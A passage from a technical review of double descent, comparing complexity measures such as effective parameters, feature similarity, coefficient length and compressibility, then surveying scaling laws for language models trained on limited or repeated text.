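4. A better count of the parameters used on new inputs does not rise after the change, and test error plotted against that count is U-shaped again.

They conclude that these experiments never contradicted the classical curve.

### Trees and boosting

A decision tree sorts inputs into groups, called leaves, and predicts the average training output in each. Belkin and colleagues first added leaves to a single tree until it could grow no further, then averaged more and more full-sized trees. Curth and colleagues repeated this on 10,000 MNIST digits and also varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. With the number of trees fixed, test error fell as leaves were added, then either rose again or levelled off. Adding trees while keeping the number of leaves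 fixed only reduced the error. Curth and colleagues could also move or remove the peak in test error by switching from adding leaves to adding trees at 50, 100 or 200 leaves.

Boosting builds a sum of small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Belkin and colleagues added trees until training error was close to zero, then averaged several independent sums. Separating these two steps in the same way gave the same result.

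*Evaluating Double Descent in Machine Learning* (Comesaña Cimadevila, 2025) tested the argument on the genomes of 500 tuberculosis samples, half of them resistant to the drug isoniazid. The squared error of a single tree was 0.137 with 2 leaves, 0.107 with 20 and 0.194 with 500. With 100 leaves per tree, going from 1 tree to 50 lowered the error from 0.136 to 0.097. Double descent appeared only when the number of leaves increased first and then the number of trees. This pattern supports Curth and colleagues, but the exact figures deserve little weight because the test set had only 150 samples and the error given for a single 500-leaf tree is 0.194 in one experiment and 0.145 in another.

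### Linear regression

The linear experiment has only one explicit setting, the number of random Fourier features, p. Curth and colleagues find a second one by rewriting the minimum-norm fit. When p exceeds n, this fit makes the same predictions as ordinary least squares on n principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the training inputs vary. Christensen (2024) derives the same equivalence in *Double Descent*. The regression therefore never has more than n free coefficients, and features beyond the n-th only change the components it uses.

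Curth and colleagues then varied the number of components and the number of excess features separately. Error traced a U-shaped curve as they added components, and fell as they added excess features. By alternating between the two kinds of increase, they produced several peaks where they chose. They also obtained a second descent in models that never interpolate.

The argument is weaker for linear regression than for trees. The tree experiments switched from one kind of model to another, but linear regression uses the same rule at every p, the shortest vector among the least-squares solutions, and the peak still appears. Fitting 5,000 components instead of 10,000 also discards the directions with the smallest singular values, which is a form of regularization. The peak disappears as a result, which is good evidence about its cause but doesn't make it an artifact. Excess features also don't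 always help, since they eventually dilute the signal in the running example.

### Counting effective parameters

Many methods predict with a weighted sum of the training outputs,

prediction at x = w₁(x)·y₁ + w₂(x)·y₂ + … + wₙ(x)·yₙ.

Statisticians call such methods smoothers. If the weights don't depend on the outputs, noise of variance σ² in the outputs adds σ² times the sum of the squared weights to the variance of the prediction. Curth and colleagues define the *effective number of parameters* on a set of inputs as

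n × the average, over those inputs, of w₁(x)² + … + wₙ(x)².

The simplest case is k nearest neighbors, which averages the outputs of the k training examples closest to x. Each of these examples gets a weight of 1/k, and the squared weights sum to 1/k, so the method uses n/k effective parameters. With k = 5, that is 8 effective parameters for 40 training examples and 32 for 160. For ordinary least squares with p below n, the count on the training inputs is exactly p, which is why statisticians adopted the definition.

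A model's effective number of parameters can be very different at training inputs and at new inputs. Christensen considers seven training inputs in three clusters, at 0, 0.5, 1, 10, 19, 19.5 and 20. A polynomial of degree 6 passes through all seven points, so at each training input it puts a weight of 1 on that input's own output and 0 on the rest, and the squared weights sum to 1. Between the first two clusters, at x = 5, its squared weights sum to about 601, while those of a parabola sum to 0.56.

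Any interpolating smoother has an effective parameter count of n on its training inputs, however large the model. Its excess risk on those inputs with freshly drawn outputs always equals the noise variance, so no second descent can appear there. Curth and colleagues suggest that statisticians did not notice double descent partly because they traditionally measured error this way. On new inputs, however, the effective parameter count stopped rising after the change of mechanism in all three experiments, and for linear regression it fell steeply.

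### The running example on the new axis

For the independent Gaussian features of the running example, the average count on new inputs is np/(n − p − 1) below the threshold and n²/(p − n − 1) above it.

| p | Effective parameters, n = 40 | Test risk, n = 40 | Effective parameters, n = 160 | Test risk, n = 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 12 | 0.460 | 9.6 | 0.375 |
| 21 | 47 | 0.640 | 24 | 0.340 |
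| 69 | 57 | 1.325 | 123 | 0.465 |
| 150 | 15 | 1.551 | 2,667 | 4.516 |
| 266 | 7.1 | 1.692 | 244 | 1.292 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 1.839 | 31 | 1.679 |

The curve folds back into two U-shaped branches, one for models below the threshold and one for models above it. With 40 examples, a model with 23 features and a model with 69 both use about 57 effective parameters, yet their test risks are 0.71 and 1.325. The effective parameter count doesn't measure the signal that the larger model loses. On MNIST, the branch for large models was lower because the excess features improved the fit.

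*A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, by Oskar Allerbo and Thomas Schön, raises the more basic objection that the effective count is defined almost in terms of test error, so double descent is absent "by construction". The running example largely supports this. Below the threshold, test risk is exactly (t(p) + σ²) · (1 + q/n), where q is the effective count and t(p) the omitted signal. Above it, test risk is the same expression plus the lost signal. The noise term that causes the peak is therefore on both axes. "By construction" is slightly too strong, because lost signal is not part of the count and could in principle produce another descent.

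There may be little conflict to resolve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, points out that double descent is consistent with the bias–variance decomposition, since it mostly reflects variance that rises sharply near the threshold and then falls. The effective parameter count tracks this variance and corrects the assumption that variance must grow with the number of parameters.

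### Neural networks

A trained network is not a smoother, because its output is not a fixed weighted sum of the training labels. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar, 2024) handles this by following training step by step. Each step changes the parameters only a little, so a linear approximation predicts the change in the network's output well. With squared loss, the approximate change is a weighted sum of the labels and the current predictions. Adding up the steps gives a weight for every training label, so the definition above can be applied.

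They trained networks with one hidden layer to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 images, and test error showed double descent as width increased. The effective parameter count on the training images rose throughout. On the test images it rose up to the threshold and fell beyond it, as it had for linear regression. This is the best evidence that the argument extends to networks, though it comes from small ones. The approximation needs small learning rates. It also needs the gradient for every training and test example at every step, which they expect to take too much computation for very large networks. Because the labels affect the gradients during training, the weights here also depend on the labels, and the count is no longer exactly a variance.

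### Similarity between features

Allerbo and Schön want a measure of what a model could fit rather than of the function it has learned. They take the feature vectors of two randomly chosen inputs and define

complexity = 1 − the average squared cosine of the angle between them.

If all inputs have parallel feature vectors, the model must treat them alike and its complexity is 0. If the vectors are perpendicular, the model can set each prediction independently and its complexity is 1. For p independent Gaussian features with equal variance, the average squared cosine is 1/p, so the running example has a complexity of 1 − 1/p. In a network, the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters replaces the feature vector. Because this gradient changes during training, the complexity is averaged over the training steps, with more weight on steps that reduce the loss more.

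On this axis, double descent remained for random Fourier features and random forests. It also remains for linear regression, where complexity increases with p. It disappeared for neural networks. In the MNIST experiment, whose peak may come from the change of initialization, the larger networks were less complex than some smaller ones. On CIFAR images, where all the networks were initialized the same way, complexity also eventually fell as width increased, so the peak disappeared there too. Boosted trees of increasing depth behaved similarly.

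The two measures therefore agree about networks but not about forests. Averaging more trees spreads each prediction over more training labels, which lowers the effective count. It also lets the model distinguish more finely between inputs, which raises the feature-similarity measure. Both results are correct, because the effective count measures sensitivity to noise and the feature-similarity measure reflects flexibility. But we cannot predict where test risk will peak from flexibility alone. In the running example at n = p = 160, the feature-similarity measure is 0.994 both without a penalty, where average risk is infinite, and with the best ridge penalty, where average risk is 0.79.

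### The length of the coefficient vector

Another candidate is the size of the fitted coefficients. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, derive test risk as a function of N, the squared length of the coefficient vector. For a linear model that includes all of its equally variable features, with total signal H, the excess risk for large samples is

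- N − H below the threshold;
- √((N − H + σ²)² + 4Hσ²) − σ² above it.

Neither n nor p appears in these formulas. Sample size determines only where on the curve a model lies. Above the threshold, the curve is lowest at N = H − σ².

For random features, Wang and colleagues find that test risk plotted against the length of the coefficient vector is U-shaped below the interpolation threshold. Above the threshold, risk rises almost in a straight line with length. Adding features there reduces both length and risk, so the plot shows no second descent, and the curve instead turns back toward shorter lengths along a different line. In their simulations with 100 examples, an overparameterized model had lower risk than an underparameterized model of equal length. In the running example, the order is reversed. With 40 examples, a model with 30 features has a squared length of 2.55 and a risk of 1.22,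 while a model with 50 features has nearly the same squared length, 2.49, but a risk of 1.79.

Length doesn't have a consistent relation to risk. With the best ridge penalty, the excess risk in the same linear model is H − N, so longer vectors predict better. Wang and colleagues don't claim that length is the best measure of capacity.

### Compressibility

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, by Andrew Gordon Wilson, calls parameter counting a poor proxy for complexity and proposes compressibility instead. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the trained model. For an error rate between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

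test error ≤ training error + √((K·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

Nobody can compute K exactly, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper limit. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, keeping the last term below 0.1 requires a description of at most about 1,440 bits. With 200,000 examples, the limit rises to about 5,770 bits, so the permitted complexity grows in proportion to n. A sharper bound of the same family guarantees an error of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

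Unlike VC dimension, K depends on the labels, because a network that memorizes random labels cannot have a short description. This answers part of Belkin's earlier objection that measures of capacity ignore noise. But the bound remains loose for models that interpolate noisy data. Suppose someone flips 10 per cent of the labels in a two-class problem. Recording which labels were flipped takes about 0.47 bits per example, so the last term is at least 0.40 for any network that fits them all, however large n is. The best possible error on new data with the same noise is 0.10.

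To support the idea that larger models are more compressible, Wilson uses *effective dimensionality*, a count of the directions in parameter space that the data tightly constrain. In both the image network and the linear model mentioned earlier, this count rose up to the threshold and then fell along with test error. Curth and colleagues object that the count doesn't fall beyond p = n in linear regression. They are right about the running example, where the count is computed from n nonzero eigenvalues. These grow as features are added, so the count approaches n from below. Each feature in Wilson's linear model contained a noisy copy of the output, so the fall past the threshold may not happen in other regressions.

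### What happens to sample size

Each measure gives a different picture of what happens in the running example when n grows from 40 to 160:

| Measure | Position of the peak | Does more data raise risk at equal complexity? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | moves from 40 to 160 | yes, from 132 to 199 parameters |
| Feature similarity | moves from 0.975 to 0.994 | yes, for the same models |
| Effective parameters on new inputs | infinitely far right for both | yes, for overparameterized models with about 31 to 100 |
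| Squared length of coefficients | infinitely far right for both | no, the curves nearly coincide above the threshold |

Measuring complexity by feature similarity only stretches the parameter-count axis, so the threshold still moves with sample size and the curves still cross. The curves also cross when complexity is measured by effective parameters, but the comparison is then between models with different numbers of features. At 57 effective parameters, the overparameterized model has 69 features and a risk of 1.33 when n is 40, and 609 features and a risk of 1.55 when n is 160. Keeping the effective count constant as n grows means adding features much faster than examples, and most of these features carry hardly any signal.

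The risk curves no longer cross when plotted against coefficient length, but changing the axis doesn't change the risk of any trained model. With 150 features, the extra data still nearly triple the test risk, while the squared length of the coefficients grows from 0.53 to 5.90. On the length axis, this harm can appear as a move along one curve instead of a crossing of two. Experimenters choose the parameter count p and the sample size n directly but learn the length only after fitting, so the crossing on the parameter axis is the relevant fact when deciding whether to add data.

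The same distinction limits how useful these measures are for choosing a model. Parameter count can be computed before training, as can feature similarity when the features are fixed. The effective parameter count of a linear smoother depends only on the inputs, but computing it for a network requires a complete training run, as do length and compressibility. Effective model complexity, the largest sample that a procedure can fit, requires many training runs.

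A measure computed after training can still help in choosing among finished models. The effective count needs no test labels, and Curth and colleagues used it to pick settings for boosted models that all had zero training error, though they call the evidence anecdotal. The method would fail in the running example, where the interpolating model with the smallest effective count is the one at p = 1,000. With 40 examples, its test risk is 1.839, compared with 1.325 for the best interpolating model. A low count shows that little noise reaches the predictions, but a model that has lost nearly all of the signal also has a low count. Error on held-out labeled data reflects both noise and lost signal.

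### Whether the peak matters in practice

Jeffares and van der Schaar go further in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), classing double descent as an "edge case" that practitioners rarely meet. They argue that it depends on measuring complexity by parameter count and that ordinary regularization removes it. They see little value in explanations that fit only this phenomenon. To parody such explanations, they "explain" a published double descent curve by the number of primes among a network's rounded parameters, a count that tracks test error closely and needs no test labels.

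The parody's objection also applies to the complexity measures above, including their own. It is easy to devise a measure that tracks a known curve, so a measure also has to predict something beyond the case it was devised for. The effective count does better than the primes because its derivation links it to variance and it gave similar results for trees, linear regression and networks. Its usefulness for selecting models is largely untested.

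Jeffares and van der Schaar themselves offer one reply to the charge of irrelevance, which is that even a rare phenomenon can correct a general theory. The classical curve implies that people should stop enlarging a model once test error rises, and double descent shows that this advice can be wrong. They also consider the objection that nobody can know in advance which explanations will prove useful, and answer that such forecasts are noisy but better than chance.

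A more direct reply is that some people do encounter the peak. Klishin and colleagues found it when reconstructing sea temperatures from about as many sensors as unknowns. This situation is common in engineering, where unpenalized least squares is a natural first choice. In the larger particle-physics experiment described earlier, a peak remained even though the researchers picked the best training epoch for each network. The claim that the peak is irrelevant is most convincing for large, well-regularized models. For small samples and unpenalized fits, the ratio of parameters to examples is still a useful warning that a model needs a penalty, and it is easy to compute before training.

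## Language models trained on limited data

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Its test risk is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the true next token, measured in nats per token on new text. Developers have mostly trained these models on so much text that each passage is used only once, and the curve of test risk against model complexity then has no peak. When text is limited and the model trains on the same passages many times, test risk rises with complexity over part of the curve, and sometimes falls again after a peak.

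### One pass over the text

During a single pass over the training data, the model predicts each batch of text before updating its parameters on it. The training loss therefore comes from text the model has not yet trained on, so it estimates test risk and on average stays above the noise floor. The model never fits its training set, so it does not reach an interpolation threshold.

Hoffmann and colleagues proposed a formula for one-pass training in 2022, which researchers often call the Chinchilla law after one of their models:

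test risk = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) describes E as the unpredictability of language, the second term as the loss added by a model that is too small, and the third as the loss added by too little data. These terms roughly match the noise floor, approximation error and estimation error. But in linear regression the estimation error grows with the number of parameters, whereas B/D^β doesn't depend on N, so under this formula test risk never rises as the model grows.

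Lovelace and colleagues fitted the formula to 60 one-pass runs on web text and got E = 1.84, A = 217, α = 0.30, B = 4,964 and β = 0.43. Under this fit, test risk with 200 million training tokens falls from 4.11 at 100 million parameters to 3.68 at 1 billion. Quadrupling the text to 800 million tokens lowers test risk by 0.63 at every model size, so the two complexity curves are parallel.

One-pass training produces a U-shaped curve if the amount of computation is fixed, because a larger model must then be trained on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues put the low point at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. The low point comes from the limited computing budget, not from fitting noise.

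### Capacity in bits

A model's ability to fit its training text depends on how much it can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small transformers on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it held 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A string can be encoded in fewer bits using the trained model if the model gives it a higher probability, and the bits saved count as memorized. As the number of strings grew, the total memorized bits rose and then levelled off. The researchers took the highest total as the model's capacity.

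Capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter for models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, although it ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 across architectures. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

Morris and colleagues then kept the model fixed and increased the amount of data. Test loss rose as the amount of data approached the model's capacity and fell quickly once the data exceeded it, on random strings and on web text. (They measured the information in the web text by how far a reference model could compress it.) This pattern is sample-wise double descent, with the threshold measured in bits instead of examples. Because capacity is proportional to the number of parameters, the model size at which test loss peaks should grow in proportion to the size of the training set, as it does in linear regression.

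Morris and colleagues suggest that a model generalizes because it can no longer store each passage separately and has to share information between passages. That may be true of text, but it can't explain the second descent on random strings, where there is nothing to generalize. Test risk can only fall there because the model stops making confident wrong predictions.

They also compare Llama 3, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, with its training set of 15 trillion tokens, which takes up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can store about 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly 1/2,000 of the training set's size. File size overstates the information in text, since text can be compressed. If each token carries 2.65 bits (E = 1.84 nats), the training set contains about 5 terabytes of information, which is about 1,400 times the model's capacity. A model would need about 11 trillion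 parameters to store it all.

By this estimate, the threshold for text is about 0.7 parameters per token, or nearer 1.4 if we count the 5 bits per token that small models typically fail to predict. Models trained on 20 or more tokens per parameter have at most 0.05 parameters per token, far below either figure, so their losses on training text and new text should be almost the same. Morris and colleagues tested this by guessing from the loss whether a passage had been in the training set. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the accuracy score fell from 96 with 19 million training examples to 55 with 171 million, where 50 is chance.

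Capacity per parameter varies with the setup. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, applied the same method to two-layer transformers that had to learn random labels for four-token inputs, and found only 0.785 bits per parameter, compared with the earlier 3.6. When they trained the networks on division in modular arithmetic, some learned the general rule without first memorizing the training answers, even though they had the capacity to store them all.

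Memorization also took much longer when the labels filled more of a network's capacity. By Song and Ye's fitted formula, a network needs about 37 epochs to learn random labels that fill a tenth of its capacity, and about 3,100 epochs if they fill half. If large language models behave similarly, one trained on its text for a dozen epochs could be far from interpolating it, even with enough capacity to store it.

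### Two hundred million tokens

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by 3 per cent a year while the computation used for training grows fourfold. To study a future in which text is scarcer than computation, they trained models on 200 million tokens with no limit on computation.

With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 300 million parameters eventually got worse with repeated passes over the text. Kim and colleagues then chose the best learning rate and number of epochs for each model size. Even so, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. By the estimate above, both have more than enough parameters to store the text, but stopping at the best epoch probably kept them well short of storing it all. The experiment therefore shows the right-hand side of a U, but not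 whether a second descent would follow.

The rise disappeared when they tuned weight decay as well:

| | 150M parameters | 300M | 600M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per parameter | 1.3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Best weight decay | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Best number of epochs | 16 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Best learning rate | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The best weight decay for the two largest models is about 30 times the usual value. Up to 600 million parameters it doubles whenever the model does, much as the best ridge penalty grows with the number of features. With these settings, test risk fell at every increase in size and closely followed

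0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43,

with N in billions. An infinitely large model would therefore reach 3.43, whereas the best model with the usual weight decay reached 3.75. This fits the theory of tuned penalties in linear regression, though Kim and colleagues fitted a curve with three free constants to only four model sizes. Repeating the runs with other random seeds moved the limit by at most 0.02.

Averaging the predictions of several models did better still:

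| Training method | Test risk |
|---|---|
| Usual weight decay, best model size | 3.75 |
| Tuned weight decay, infinitely large model | 3.43 |
| Infinitely many models with 300M parameters | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings chosen for averaging | 3.27 |
| Infinitely many, infinitely large models | 3.17 |

All but the first of these figures are extrapolations. Averaging worked best with more epochs and less weight decay, so each model fitted more of the noise, and averaging then cancelled much of it. Kim and colleagues estimate that the usual method would need 2.29 times as much text to match the limit of 3.43, and 5.17 times as much to match 3.17. Without any extrapolation, averaging five models with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the usual method would with 3.75 times as much text.

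They also used eight averaged models to generate extra text, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on the original and generated text together. Its test risk was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained on the original text alone. Test risk can evidently vary a good deal with the training method, even when the parameter count and the original text stay the same.

### How fast the best size grows

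Kim and colleagues removed the low point of the curve by tuning every model. Two larger studies kept the low point, and we can use the formulas they fitted to work out how it moves as the amount of text grows.

*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied models that learn to fill in randomly masked tokens anywhere in a passage, instead of always predicting the next one. Its more than 20,000 runs differed in the number of parameters, unique tokens and epochs. For a given amount of text, test risk was a U-shaped function of model size, and a minority of runs showed double descent. More unique text delayed overfitting and lowered the best achievable test risk.

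From their fitted formula, they calculated the best combination of size and epochs for each amount of text:

| Unique tokens | Best number of parameters | Best number of epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95 million | 356 |
| 1 billion | 222 million | 569 |
| 10 billion | 518 million | 910 |
| 100 billion | 1.6 billion | 1,151 |
| 1 trillion | 3.7 billion | 1,842 |

As the text grows a thousandfold, from 1 billion to 1 trillion tokens, the best model size grows 17-fold, which is an exponent of 0.41. The exponent is about 0.37 for each tenfold increase in text except the one from 10 to 100 billion tokens, where it is 0.49 and the number of epochs grows more slowly than elsewhere. The higher value may come from the numerical search for the optimum, so 0.37 is probably closer to what the formula implies.

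Ni and colleagues have no theoretical justification for the formula. It assumes a single descent, so before fitting it they cut off the part of any run where test risk had a second peak. The formula tends to give too many epochs and too small a model compared with the actual optima. Its noise floor is practically zero, while their formula for one-pass training has a floor of 2.41, and they warn that the lowest predicted risks may be unattainable. The last row of the table is also a long extrapolation, to about 40,000 times the largest compute budget in their one-pass experiments.

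For ordinary next-token models, Lovelace and colleagues added a penalty for rereading to the one-pass formula:

P · R^δ · (N/U^γ)^κ.

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of epochs after the first. The data term still includes every token read, counting repeats, so rereading both helps and harms. In an earlier formula, published by Muennighoff and colleagues in 2023, repeated text becomes less and less useful but never harmful. Kim and colleagues point out that Muennighoff's team removed most of the overfitted runs before fitting that formula.

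With the usual weight decay, Lovelace and colleagues found δ = 1.68, κ = 1.35 and γ = 0.64. Because δ is above 1, each additional epoch does more harm than the one before. The penalty also brings back the U. With eight epochs, their coefficients give these test risks:

| Parameters | 200 million unique tokens | 800 million unique tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 3.50 | 3.23 |
| 260 million | **3.21** | 2.85 |
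| 540 million | 3.32 | **2.80** |
| 1 billion | 3.72 | 2.86 |

Lovelace and colleagues fitted the penalty to multi-epoch runs with at most about 500 million parameters, so the last two rows are extrapolations. Quadrupling the text roughly doubles the best size. In general, setting the slope of the formula to zero for a fixed number of epochs gives

N^(α+κ) proportional to U^(γκ),

so the best size grows as U^0.52. With a weight decay of 1.0, the fitted constants change and the exponent rises to 0.85. Neither value is precise. A simpler penalty with a single constant, P · R · N/U, gives an exponent of 0.77 for the usual weight decay and fits the runs almost as well.

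All of these exponents are below 1, as the growth law for linear regression suggests. If the storage threshold grows in proportion to the amount of text, the best model size grows more slowly than the threshold. However, the exponents range from 0.37 to 0.85, which is too wide a spread to support a numerical rule. Some of the spread comes from weight decay and from whether the number of epochs is fixed or chosen separately for each amount of text.

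The model size with the lowest test risk at a fixed number of epochs is also not the best use of a fixed amount of computation. For 500 million unique tokens, the one-pass formula gave an optimum of 700 million parameters and 10 epochs, while the formula with the penalty gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger one had the lower perplexity, 17.7 against 20.4.

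Strong weight decay cut the constant in the simpler penalty by about 70 per cent, from 0.023 to 0.007, but it made models worse at every compute budget when they trained on the text only once. The usual value of 0.1 may therefore be far too low when text is scarce, though sensible when it is plentiful.

### Whether more text can make a model worse

The unregularized translation transformers of 2019 did worse at intermediate sizes when trained on more data. In the formula with the penalty, more unique text lowers test risk at every model size, so the curves for different amounts of text can't cross. But Lovelace and colleagues say their formula does not cover double descent, so the curves of real models might still cross.

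Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer more direct evidence in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100, 200, 300 and 400 million tokens, and tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs for all 20 combinations. The curves for different amounts of text moved further apart as the models grew. A large model gains more from extra text than a small one, which can make little use of it.

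The one-pass formula predicts the same gain for all sizes, so it fits these results poorly. Xu and colleagues propose a formula in which parameters and text limit each other:

test risk = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ).

Only the parameter term matters when text is unlimited, and only the text term matters when model size is unlimited. The constant ρ sets how sharply the formula changes between these two limits. When fitted to the three smaller amounts of text, the formula predicted the results for 400 million tokens with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the one-pass formula.

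With every model tuned, the curve has no low point, but we can still estimate where extra parameters stop helping much. The two terms in the brackets are equal when N is proportional to U^(1/(1+α)), or about U^0.87 with the fitted constants. The fitted limit for infinitely large models falls from 3.31 with 100 million tokens to 2.83 with 400 million. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their models and data sets are small by current standards.

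They also tested whether models that fill in masked tokens really perform better when text is scarce. With 257 million parameters, 100 million tokens and a weight decay of 0.1, such a model had a test risk of at most 3.60, and a next-token model had a test risk of 3.88. Strong weight decay lowered these figures to 3.48 and 3.42. Because the masked model's figure is an upper bound, the remaining difference doesn't mean that it is worse. Much of the original difference therefore came from weak regularization, and stronger weight decay might also have flattened the U-shaped curves of Ni and colleagues.

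Adding masking to weight decay lowered test risk a little further. Xu and colleagues trained next-token models on both clean text and text with random tokens hidden. Test risk fell from 3.347 to 3.317 at 1.4 billion parameters, but by only about 0.006 at 72 million. They estimate that for very large models trained on 200 to 400 million tokens, masking helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much text.

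### Stopping before the rise

In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained models without weight decay and looked for the number of epochs that gave the lowest test risk. For a model with 85 million parameters, this number was between 9 and 14, depending on the size of the training set, which ranged from 10 million to 100 million tokens. With 100 million tokens, it fell from 21 for the smallest models to 6 for the largest, which had 680 million parameters.

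At their best epochs, larger models still generally had lower test risk, but only slightly. Ten times as many parameters reduced the part of the test risk above the fitted floor by about 5 per cent, whereas ten times as much text reduced it by about 32 per cent. The shape of the network also affected test risk. Of two models with about 170 million parameters, the deeper and narrower one reached a test risk of 3.86 and the shallower and wider one 3.92.

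This seems to conflict with the result of Kim and colleagues, whose largest model got worse even with a tuned number of epochs. Both studies went up to about seven parameters per token, so size alone can't explain the difference. Yang and colleagues kept the learning rate constant and picked the best point in one long run, while Kim and colleagues trained a separate model for each number of epochs and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of each run. Neither study isolates the effect of this difference in training.

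Yang and colleagues explain the late rise using random-feature models with as many parameters as training examples and no noise in the labels. Late in training, part of the expected test risk grows as the square root of training time, because predictions depend more and more on which random features a model has. Averaging several models with different features divides this part by the number of models, but can't remove errors the models share from learning from the same data. The growth eventually stops in models away from the interpolation threshold.

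In the language-model experiments, averaging also reduced the late rise in test risk and moved the best stopping time to later epochs. Averaging four models with 85 million parameters each gave a test risk 0.16 lower than that of a single model twice as wide, which had the same total number of parameters. The theory agrees with these results only in broad outline because it has no equivalent of the features that a transformer learns.

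Fu and Zhan (2026) also found a regular pattern with early stopping, in *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval*. They took pretrained language models of several sizes and trained them further on 5,000 to 320,000 search queries paired with relevant passages. The lowest test loss before overfitting was roughly proportional to N^(−0.16) · U^(−0.21), where N is model size and U is the number of unique pairs. Under this formula, four times as much data lowers the loss by about 25 per cent at every model size. The curves of loss against model size for different amounts of data get closer together as models grow, unlike those of Xu and colleagues, but they don't cross.

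### Repeating a tenth of the text

Even a large collection of mostly unique text contains some duplicates. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) studied their effect in models with 34 to 344 million parameters. In each run, nine tenths of the training tokens came from documents used once, and the rest came from a smaller pool of documents used R times. Raising R made the pool smaller but left the total amount of training text and computation unchanged.

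Test risk peaked at an intermediate number of repeats, which was about 1,400 repeats of a 50,000-token pool for the smallest model and about 155 repeats of a 4.5-million-token pool for the largest. Across the models, the most harmful number of repeats fell as N^(−0.96).

At the peak, test risk was 1 to 4 per cent higher than without repeats, but making up even a small difference takes a lot of extra computation. In the worst case, the largest model did no better than a model trained without repeats using two thirds of the computation. Chudnovsky and colleagues based this comparison on a curve fitted to six runs, and they are more certain of the peak than of the exact amount of computation lost.

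This peak is far from the capacity threshold of Morris and colleagues. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the most harmful pool would fill less than 2 per cent of the largest model's capacity, and even less of the smallest one's. The rest of the text also uses that capacity, so memorization can do harm before a model runs out of room.

Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a linear regression without label noise. The model is given only some of the relevant features, and the training set contains exact duplicates. The missing features act as noise, as in the running example, and test risk again peaks at an intermediate number of copies.
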